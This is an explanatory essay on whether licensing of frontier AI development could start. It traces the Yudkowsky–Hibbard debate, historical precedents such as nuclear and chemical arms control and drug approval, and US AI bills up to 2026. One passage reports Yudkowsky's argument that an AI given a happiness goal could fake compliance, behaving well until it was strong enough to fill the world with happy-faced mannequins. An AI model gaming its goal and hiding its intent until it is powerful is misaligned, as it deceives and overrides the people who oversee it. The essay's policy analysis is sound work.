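# Could government licensing of advanced AI get started? The mechanisms, the evidence and the objection that it never would

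## What licensing AI development means, and the claim that it could never start

A license to develop AI is a permission that a developer must hold from the government before training an AI system, using it internally or releasing it. The government can refuse or withdraw the license. People have proposed such licenses for more than twenty years, and for about as long, critics have replied that a licensing regime would never start, or would not last if it did. For most of that time neither side had actual events to cite, but in 2026 American developers began waiting for federal approval of their most capable models, although no statute requires it. This practice is called de facto licensing.

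A license differs from other rules because the government can refuse permission before an activity begins. In the United States, nobody may run a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can also revoke it. Registration requires only that people identify themselves, as drone owners do when they give the aviation authority a name and address before flying. A transparency duty requires a firm to publish information, such as the ingredients on a food packet, but no official approves the recipe. Under voluntary testing, a toaster manufacturer might send a new model to a private laboratory for a safety mark that federal law does not require. Liability applies after harm has occurred, as when the maker of a faulty ladder pays the customer who fell off it. Under an outright ban, nobody can apply for permission. States that have joined the Chemical Weapons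 Convention, for example, may not make chemical weapons at all.

These categories overlap more than the examples suggest. A registration duty becomes close to a license once the agency can remove a firm from the register, and a license whose conditions nobody can meet is a ban. The second case matters for the history because several early critics argued against bans and then used the same arguments against regulation in general.

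Three technical terms recur in licensing proposals. A frontier model, which most recent proposals would license, is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. Compute is the number of operations used to train or run a model, and the word also covers the chips that perform them. Regulators like compute because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. If a government revokes such a model's license, it cannot recall the copies. Licenses can also apply to hardware. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a regime that would track and license both frontier models and critical hardware components, and concludes that a robust version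 would almost certainly need new legislation.

### The argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, according to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) laid out a theory of how to do it. "Friendly" was the institute's word for an AI that reliably benefits humans. Yudkowsky also spent a few pages on whether Congress should enforce the theory by law, and concluded that it should not. If anyone launched such an effort, Yudkowsky wrote, "I would expect the final set of regulations adopted to be completely unworkable."

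Yudkowsky argued that legislators would pick the rules that sounded most plausible to them, which would be unbreakable commands like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He considered such commands useless. A review board of distinguished scientists would help only if at least one leading project were less competent than the board, and that benefit would have to outweigh the chaos the board caused in all the other projects. He also thought a court could not check compliance, and compared the task to enforcing a law that requires programmers to write modular code. Someone who doesn't grasp the concept will write code that looks modular but isn't. In his view, no law could both be verifiable by a court and guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed.

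None of this means that Congress would fail to act. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* warned that a public panic could get unworkable policies implemented. It did make one argument about starting, in a passage on Yudkowsky's preferred alternative of picking a good technology and speeding it up. It argued that supporters of a project do some good from the first dollar, whereas regulation achieves nothing until its backers have enough political power.

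Two years later, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticized this position in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He argued that however good the researchers' intentions, the values of the most powerful AIs would come from the organizations that owned them: profit for corporations, political and military power for governments. He thought only a broad public movement could force those owners to protect everyone else, and that it would have to work through regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He compared this to the regulation of dangerous products and pollution. He also guessed that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than the five-thousand-dollar ones on researchers' desks.

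Yudkowsky replied within a day, on the mailing lists where Hibbard had posted the critique, that Hibbard's proposal rested on six false assumptions about AI. One was that government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. Another was that AI would improve gradually, with no first system getting far ahead of the rest by rewriting itself. Yudkowsky argued that the danger lay in accidents by people who did not understand what they were building, and that no guidelines he could write would make such people safe. For computer programs with large social effects but no capacity for rapid self-improvement, he conceded that he might "write it off as ordinary politics."

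Hibbard replied that the public already expects government workers to regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants, and that the proposal had not assumed the job would be simple. This is a fair answer to the charge of general incompetence but a weaker one to the narrower point. Engineers knew what makes a reactor unsafe, but nobody in 2003 knew what would make a machine unsafe if it was smarter than its examiners.

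Hibbard was the first person on these lists to advocate AI regulation in detail, and his message of 26 May 2003 was more specific about politics than anything from the other side. He wrote that governments could prohibit AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He called prohibition "technically impossible and politically unlikely", because people would want the benefits and outlaws would build AI anyway. He thought leaving it alone was politically impossible, because voters would become frightened once machines surprised them with their intelligence, and politicians would follow. He did not expect regulation to start early, because he thought that moment was decades away, and he thought regulating before then would be counterproductive.

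Yudkowsky then issued a challenge that he said no proponent had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". Hibbard took it up on 29 May, after admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement. His draft has most of the parts of a modern licensing scheme.

Under Hibbard's proposal, any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only built-in goal, and it would learn to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that this threshold, N, was 10^15. Harmless learning programs above the threshold could get case-by-case exemptions, with inspections. In the strict version, only a government project modeled on the Manhattan Project could build anything above the threshold. In the looser version, the government would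 also license outside projects, place inspectors inside their design teams, and put the burden of proof on the designers. Hibbard would enforce the rules through hardware, because chips are everywhere but few factories make them. Chips faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would carry a circuit that detects when someone has wired many of them together for one large task and shuts them down unless the site holds an inspection certificate. Alternatively, governments could forbid open sale of such chips and reserve them for certified server centers. Police would recruit informers among the experts. Treaties would bar military use of learning machines above the threshold and set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

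Hibbard listed ways the plan could fail, among them a new kind of computer that makes very fast computing cheap and a project that reaches human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of N. The value of N is now badly outdated. It was meant to identify machines significantly smarter than people, but a single Nvidia H100, a data-center chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second. The idea of controlling AI through a small number of chip factories has held up much better.

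Yudkowsky objected to the draft's content. As quoted in Hibbard's reply of 30 May, he argued that a machine with this goal could satisfy it with countless microscopic mannequins wearing happy faces, and would behave well only until it was strong enough to make them. He added that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent system would model what makes people happy over the long term, and that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. Hibbard had shown that one can write down who needs a license and how inspectors might catch those without one, but defining what an applicant must prove to get a license was a separate and harder problem. It remains so to a degree, and the same gap recurs throughout the later debate.

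Three years later Hibbard challenged the institute in return. He asked whether, if government would not enforce the institute's safe design, the institute intended to build AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, who would enforce the design? His challenge has some force, because a critic who rejects regulation still has to explain what happens to everyone else's projects. Few people in these circles argued for regulation, though. Hughes (2006), writing on a related list, agreed that discussions of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) had paid too little attention to regulation.

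### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky (2008) put the skeptical case more generally in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which sorts strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to go along with them. A local strategy needs one group with enough will, talent and money to finish a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries of the United Nations. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, so a single defector or small group can wreck it.

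Yudkowsky thought majoritarian strategies could sometimes work, "if you have decades in which to do your work". He added that history books record the movements that won and leave out the far larger number that failed. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than pushing through a global political change. Speeding up a beneficial technology can be done locally, while slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian task. Halting it altogether tends to require unanimity, which Yudkowsky treated as impossible.

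Licensing has no fixed place in this scheme, because a majority can pass a licensing law but majority compliance may not be enough to make it work. In the chapter's argument, that depends on the technology and what it lets the remaining violators do. If a majority of safe AIs can protect people from a minority of unsafe ones, and the first AI cannot do catastrophic damage alone, then imperfect rules are worth having. For that case, Yudkowsky suggested legislation that might require researchers to report their safety strategies publicly or pay penalties when their AIs cause damage. The first is a transparency duty and the second a form of liability, so neither is a license. If instead the first system to cross some threshold of intelligence determines the outcome for everyone, licensing fails even if ninety-nine projects comply and only one evades it. Yudkowsky considered sharp jumps in intelligence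 more likely and planned for them.

The scheme leaves out the size of the group that would have to be unanimous, which bears directly on licensing. Getting every person with a computer to hold back is hopeless, but getting every company that can afford a frontier training run to do so is difficult, not hopeless. The chapter barely discusses this middle case.

### Garages, arms races and review boards

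John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, rejected the small-group possibility in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He wrote mainly against Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 urged humanity to relinquish technologies leading to strong AI. McGinnis argued that relinquishment would not work, and he extended that conclusion to effective regulation among competing sovereign states. He reasoned that AI brings military advantage, so no country will give it up alone, and if the United States did, rogue nations would have more reason to pursue it. He expected a global agreement to face the obstacles that nuclear disarmament has faced, and worse ones, because there are many routes to strong AI and none of them needs a bomb program's infrastructure. He wrote that "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." He therefore called verifying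 a treaty "a nonstarter" and thought even a purely domestic ban would be hard to enforce.

McGinnis tied these conclusions to the technology and geopolitics of the time, so a change in either can undo them. The technology has since changed, and frontier models now come out of data centers that cost billions of dollars. On this point Hibbard guessed better in 2003 than McGinnis did in 2010, although the cost of reproducing any given model falls over time. Scherer had already seen the shift by 2015. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a summary by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell of the debate on the forum LessWrong, reports Scherer's argument that regulators might be able to reach AI after all, because large corporations and government bodies were doing more and more of the work. Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* opens with the massive private investment then under way at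 firms such as Google, Facebook, Amazon and Baidu.

McGinnis himself proposed that the government fund friendly AI, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists awarding the grants, as at the National Institutes of Health. He argued that the government lacks the knowledge to write clear requirements for a safe project. Yet the panels would have to choose projects with "appropriate safeguards", and if scientists can make that judgment for a grant, it isn't obvious why they couldn't make it for a license. The main difference is that an applicant who is refused a grant may still go ahead with other funding.

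Others wanted such panels to have the power to restrict research. Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed AI research review boards modeled on the boards that vet medical research. Experts would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as mail sorting, or might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to solve problems in any domain. Research that might lead to AGI would face restrictions ranging from supervision or a cap on funding to a total ban. In its strictest form, this system amounts to licensing research, and it applies earlier than almost any later proposal, before an experiment has begun. The board would also have to forecast where the research might lead, and McGinnis had pointed out that scientists themselves struggle to predict which discoveries will advance AI in the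 long run. Yampolskiy and Fox did not say who would set up the boards or how they would bind a company that needs no grant. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) later developed a milder version, a review committee based on those for biosafety, with some features taken from human and animal research committees.

By the mid-2010s, regulation had become a respectable option among people who worried about AGI. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015) surveyed the field and listed regulation among the five most promising proposals for the medium term, along with confining AGIs and building ones that only answer questions. According to the survey, a proposal has to ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. How well any proposal meets that standard depends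 on how fast AGI gains power, a point Yudkowsky had made in 2008.

Kaj_Sotala and colleagues summarize two further arguments. Goertzel and Pitt suggested in 2012 that starting a regime might take a "Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes AGI evident to the public and to policy makers, much as Hibbard had expected. They worried that full human-level AGI could then arrive before negotiators finished an arms control treaty. Kaushal and Nolan objected in 2015 that rules would give a speed advantage to any project willing to get around them, and like McGinnis they preferred government funding.

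### Three claims and five premises

Later arguments tend to mix three claims that the early texts let us separate. The first is that licensing would not start, because no legislature or government would adopt it. The second is that it would start and fail, because the rules would miss the danger or people would evade them. The third is that it would start, take effect, and do harm. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument is mostly the second claim, with some of the third. McGinnis made the first claim about an international treaty, and the third about the United States restraining itself alone. A more recent essay, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, makes only the third claim, since it assumes that heavy regulation passes and asks what would go wrong afterwards. It therefore gives no evidence about whether such a law would pass, except that good arguments about harm may reduce the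 votes for it.

The claim that licensing could never start is therefore stronger than most of the earlier arguments it supposedly comes from. Testing it requires breaking it into premises that events could prove false.

1. No government will adopt a licensing regime before a disaster. One statute passed without a catastrophe would refute this. Hibbard, and Goertzel and Pitt, thought a startling display of capability might do, and Yudkowsky feared that mere panic would. De facto licensing is an awkward case, since a government is exercising the power without having adopted the law.

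2. No workable legal line can separate the systems that need a license from those that do not. The line has to be clear enough for a court and has to keep its meaning as the technology changes. Hibbard's 10^15 met the first condition and failed the second. Yudkowsky's demand in 2001 was stricter, that obeying the law should guarantee safety. A licensing line needs less than that, because it only decides whom the regulator examines.

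3. No regulator will be competent and fast enough. Hibbard's answer was to make designers prove their case to the inspectors, which moves much of the labor to the developer but leaves the inspectors to judge the proof. The premise would weaken if government examiners regularly found serious dangers that developers had missed or played down, and did so before the model was obsolete.

4. Violators cannot be found or stopped. Everything here hangs on the price of a dangerous system. At garage prices McGinnis is right. At several billion dollars a violator has to hide buildings, power lines and a large staff, and Hibbard's informers start to look like a sensible idea.

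5. Rival states will not join. Hibbard called unregulated countries "a disturbing problem" and could offer only the hope that democracies would spread and cooperate. Shulman (2011) noted that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, which gives states a reason to race. This premise can do its damage at two different moments: a government may decline to license its own developers for fear of falling behind, or it may license them and then watch a rival build the system anyway.

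## What started earlier controls on dangerous technologies

The premise that no government will license AI before a disaster is a claim about triggers, the events that turn a known danger into enforced rules. Knowledge of a danger rarely leads to controls by itself, because the few people a control would burden heavily fight it, while everyone else gains a little and hardly notices. A frightening event changes this for a while. Politicians then turn to whatever draft is ready, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the people it would burden can block it.

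The table dates six cases, with a separate row for each control when a case produced more than one. A "first serious proposal" means the first concrete plan from a government or from leading scientists. Each delay is the difference between two calendar years. Deciding which event triggered a control takes judgment, and a historian could defend other choices.

| Control | First serious proposal | Trigger | In force | Years from proposal | Years from trigger |
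|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1944 | Atomic bombings, 1945 | Never | – | – |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1953 | End of the US nuclear monopoly, 1949 | 1957 | 4 | 8 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 1970 | 12 | 8 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 | No disaster; US renunciation, 1969 | 1975 | 6 | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1969 | Gas attack on Halabja, 1988 | 1997 | 28 | 9 |
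| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | 1989 | 15 | 4 |
| US safety review of new drugs | 1933 | Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | 1938 | 5 | 1 |
| US gain-of-function funding pause | 2012 | Federal laboratory accidents, 2014 | 2014 | 2 | 0 |
| US gain-of-function funding ban | 2012 | Covid-19, 2020 | 2026 | 14 | 6 |

Excluding the Baruch Plan, the median delay is nine years from the proposal and six years from the trigger. Both controls that followed their triggers within about a year were domestic.

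### Nuclear weapons

Some physicists tried to control the atomic bomb before it existed. Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited success, and in 1944 Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki then gave the idea a highly visible trigger. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international body that would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

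*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some of them try to explain why the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously discussed ideas that would normally have looked naive, until Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics eroded support. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. It was easy to see it that way because the United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop developing bombs before it had any. The Soviet Union stood to give up the most and could veto the plan, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

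The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, at first required little of its member states. President Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, in a speech warning that the United States no longer had a monopoly on atomic weapons (*AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age*, The National Interest, 2025). Member states would get help with nuclear power, and the earliest inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors (Belfield, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). Intrusive inspections came later, and 178 of the 193 members of the United Nations now belong to the IAEA.

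Most of the restraint came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Ireland first proposed such an agreement in 1958. Four years later the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war, and Kennedy reportedly put the chance that it would have ended in nuclear war at one in three or more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that states believed in the danger strongly enough to accept inspections they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

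Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the states without bombs bore most of the burden, while the five recognized nuclear powers kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate about them. The treaty has 191 parties. According to the notes in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty against superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It, people generally credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever signing, and North Korea signed, left and then built its own.

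### Chemical and biological weapons

Diplomats handled chemical and biological weapons together until 1969, when Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological ones. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons program that November, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. No disaster prompted the convention, which shows that states can act before a catastrophe. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions, suggests that agreement was easy because biological weapons are unreliable and hard to control, and armies can use conventional weapons instead for most military purposes.

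The Biological Weapons Convention also shows that governments may agree only to weak controls. It has no inspectorate, so joining demanded almost nothing of them and cheating carried almost no penalty. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret biological weapons program, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A later effort to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

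The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four times as long as the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union and its allies had offered a draft ban on both chemical and biological weapons in 1969, but negotiators spent years arguing about inspections. Iraq used gas against Iranian troops in the 1980s and against the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, and soon afterwards the end of the Cold War removed much of the Soviet resistance to foreign inspectors. The convention took effect in 1997 and set up an organization to inspect declared facilities and oversee the destruction of stockpiles. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, spent many billions of dollars destroying them, and chemical companies had to open their plants to inspectors. The last declared stockpile was gone by 2023. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and the organization's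 investigators reported this publicly.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the nuclear and chemical regimes as the strongest precedents for binding, inspected rules on AI, but both were slow to set up. The difference between six years for a regime without inspection and twenty-eight for one with it suggests that inspection is what takes time, and that a regime without it can start much sooner but achieve much less.

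### Ozone and medicines

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, and called for a halt to releases. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978, but international talks moved slowly until British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. That measurement prompted governments to sign the Montreal Protocol two years later, although there were no identifiable victims and researchers had not fully settled what caused the hole.

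The politics of the Montreal Protocol were unusually favorable. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, could expect to sell the replacements. Consumers paid a little more for refrigerators, and from 1990 a fund from richer countries covered much of the cost to poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has nearly ended. Atmospheric measurements have also revealed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They traced much of the rise to eastern China and later found that emissions had fallen again.

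American drug approval is the closest case to a license for AI, since it needed only one government and applies before a product reaches the public. A 1906 law regulated labels but let companies sell untested medicines. Reformers introduced a stronger bill in 1933, but it stalled. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only on the technicality that "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none.

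Congress passed the new law in June 1938, requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could start selling the drug after sixty days unless the FDA objected. In 1962 Congress turned this right to object into a license by requiring the FDA's explicit approval, along with proof that a drug works. It did so in response to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. The system has lasted almost nine decades, although manufacturers had to pay for the tests and patients waited longer for useful drugs.

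### The gain-of-function challenge

Skeptics say that anyone hopeful about AI controls should first win a ban on gain-of-function research, which in this debate means experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, usually to learn how they might evolve. Such a ban looks easy to win because the work earns little money and, after a pandemic, the danger needs little explanation. If reformers cannot win there, the skeptics argue, they should not promise to restrain an industry.

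*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the American record. In late 2011 a federal advisory board reviewed two papers whose authors had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012 the papers' main authors and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such work for sixty days, but the pause lasted about a year. In 2013 the health department wrote funding rules for H5N1 research. The rules defined which experiments needed review, set criteria for approval (one was that the virus could have arisen naturally) and gave the decision to officials above the funding agency. A refusal blocked the grant, so approval was already, in form, a license for scientists who depended on federal money.

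The next trigger was a series of accidents at federal laboratories. In 2014 the laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but that October the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

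Skeptics saw this history as strong evidence for their view. The moratorium had restricted only government funding, and the government dropped it after three years. Even after Covid-19, which some scientists thought might have started in a laboratory, no ban followed for years. The skeptics' explanation was that researchers cared intensely about their work, while the public cared only a little about stopping it.

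Part of that argument is now out of date. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous work, and on 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy forbids federal funding for experiments that seek or risk any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, if serious harm to society could result. A new independent board reviews doubtful cases and should normally finish within ninety days. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

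According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research, regardless of who funds it, would require a statute. One related bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a federal board to oversee life-science research. Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* reports that a Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025. AIP's tracking page, *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*, lists no later step.

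The restrictions have held up research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain frozen and that about half concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease. It also quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as worrying that the vague wording could make the policy either too lax or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. How well the ban holds is unknown, since agencies had until mid-November 2026 just to issue their guidance.

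So reformers have partly met the challenge, fourteen years after the first pause in gain-of-function research and six years after the start of a pandemic. They did it through federal funding, which gives the government little leverage over AI. A virologist who loses federal money usually has to stop the research, while the leading AI companies raise their money from investors and customers. Licensing AI would require a statute, which gain-of-function reformers still lack, or some other means of controlling the companies.

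The usual reply to the challenge is that gain-of-function research is a selective example. Atomic inspection was surely harder to win than a research ban, because it affected the most important weapons of the most powerful states, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency exists. Governments also adopt many ambitious policies that attract little public attention once experts agree on them. And an established agency, the National Institutes of Health, both funded and oversaw gain-of-function research and had little reason to welcome outsiders, whereas officials facing AI had no settled view and kept asking experts what to do.

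This reply refutes the claim that hard controls never start, but it is weaker evidence that AI controls will start soon. The IAEA began by handing out benefits, which win support more easily than a prohibition does. Experts disagreed in virology, where rival groups of scientists issued opposing statements in 2014, and they disagree about AI. AI may have lacked an incumbent agency, but it has incumbent companies with far more money than any virology laboratory. The gain-of-function record is better used to estimate how long it takes to win a contested ban than to prove that nobody can.

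### Which conditions AI meets

A visible disaster helped in most of these cases, but the Biological Weapons Convention started without one, and the Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. There have been AI incidents and alarming demonstrations, but no catastrophe that everybody blames on AI. The ozone hole suggests that a clear enough measurement might prompt controls without a disaster.

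AI compares best with earlier controlled technologies on the number of producers. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. Regulators would need to watch only five to ten large companies. This assumes that the most capable models will keep needing huge amounts of compute, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

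Of the conditions that helped start earlier controls, the availability of substitutes is the one advanced AI meets least well. A refrigerator works without CFCs and an army can fight without nerve gas, but a company told to do without frontier AI has nothing comparable to switch to. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that military and economic competition each drive AI separately, so an agreement that eased one would leave the other in place.

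The great powers' interest in controlling AI is unsettled. Boudreaux and colleagues think a multilateral agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would look like, as the superpowers eventually did for nuclear weapons. Finke expects that any states willing to negotiate would already fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain what would make them willing to negotiate.

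The chips used for advanced AI are easier to inspect than the models themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that advanced chips, like nuclear material, can be counted and come from few suppliers. A finished model is a file, which can be copied. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that AI that is dangerous, expensive and tied to physical assets may suit controls like those on nuclear technology, while genetic engineering might be the better precedent for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. Any given model moves toward the second group as it becomes cheaper to reproduce, so the nuclear comparison fits only the newest systems, and only for a time.

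### How far the comparison reaches

Six cases are very few, and they are not independent. The NPT relied on the IAEA, and the two weapons conventions came out of the same talks. The sample also favors success, as Yudkowsky complained in 2008 about history books in general, because a list of treaties includes only controls that got started. The Baruch Plan failed but appears here because it is famous, and most disasters that led to no law are missing. The delays from trigger to control are especially likely to look short, because people identify an event as a trigger only after it has led to controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, claims only that its precedents show similar mechanisms are feasible, with no guarantee that they would achieve their aims for AI.

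Frontier AI also differs from these earlier technologies in its commercial value. Atomic bombs had no commercial market in 1946, and CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. Frontier AI is the main product of some of its developers and has uses across the economy. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz answers that the differences can themselves make a comparison useful, by showing which successful nuclear policies would fail for AI.

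Speed is the most serious difference. A nine-year delay was tolerable for CFCs, which damage the ozone layer over decades, but AI developers replace their best models within months. Belfield acknowledges that international institutions for AI might take "years or decades" to build, but a domestic license could come much faster. Congress passed the 1938 drug law about nine months after the first poisoned bottles went on sale. It could act that quickly partly because reformers had kept a bill in front of it for the previous five years.

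## How political support turns into a statute

Congress has also considered AI bills for years and passed very few. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, from Aipolis, cites a Brennan Center for Justice count of more than 150 AI bills introduced in 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. One of them would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power. In 2025, the next Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. The act shows that Congress can legislate on AI, but it put almost no burden on frontier developers, and a licensing requirement would put a considerable one on them.

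In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a more recent poll by the newsletter Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Neither poll shows how many people would change their vote over the issue, and people who favor rules may not favor licensing. More than a year after the Gallup survey, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

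### What the states passed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and that it could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

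A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million. Illinois followed with SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison covering developments through June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that match what companies already do became law.

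The legislatures of California and New York both passed stronger bills than their governors would accept. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that getting the governor's signature may be the hardest step. None of these laws creates a licensing system, and the stronger versions wouldn't have either, because the developer would have decided whether its own model was too risky and the state would have gone to court afterwards.

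### From a hacking model to a federal bill

The main federal bill began with an announcement about what an AI model could do. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that would override state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), he finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. This roughly matches the prediction by Hibbard, and later by Goertzel and Pitt, that a startling capability would move politicians to act even without casualties.

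Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft had four more backers, two from each party, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, report accidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The auditors would be private bodies called independent verification organizations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would license them to check developers' safety claims.

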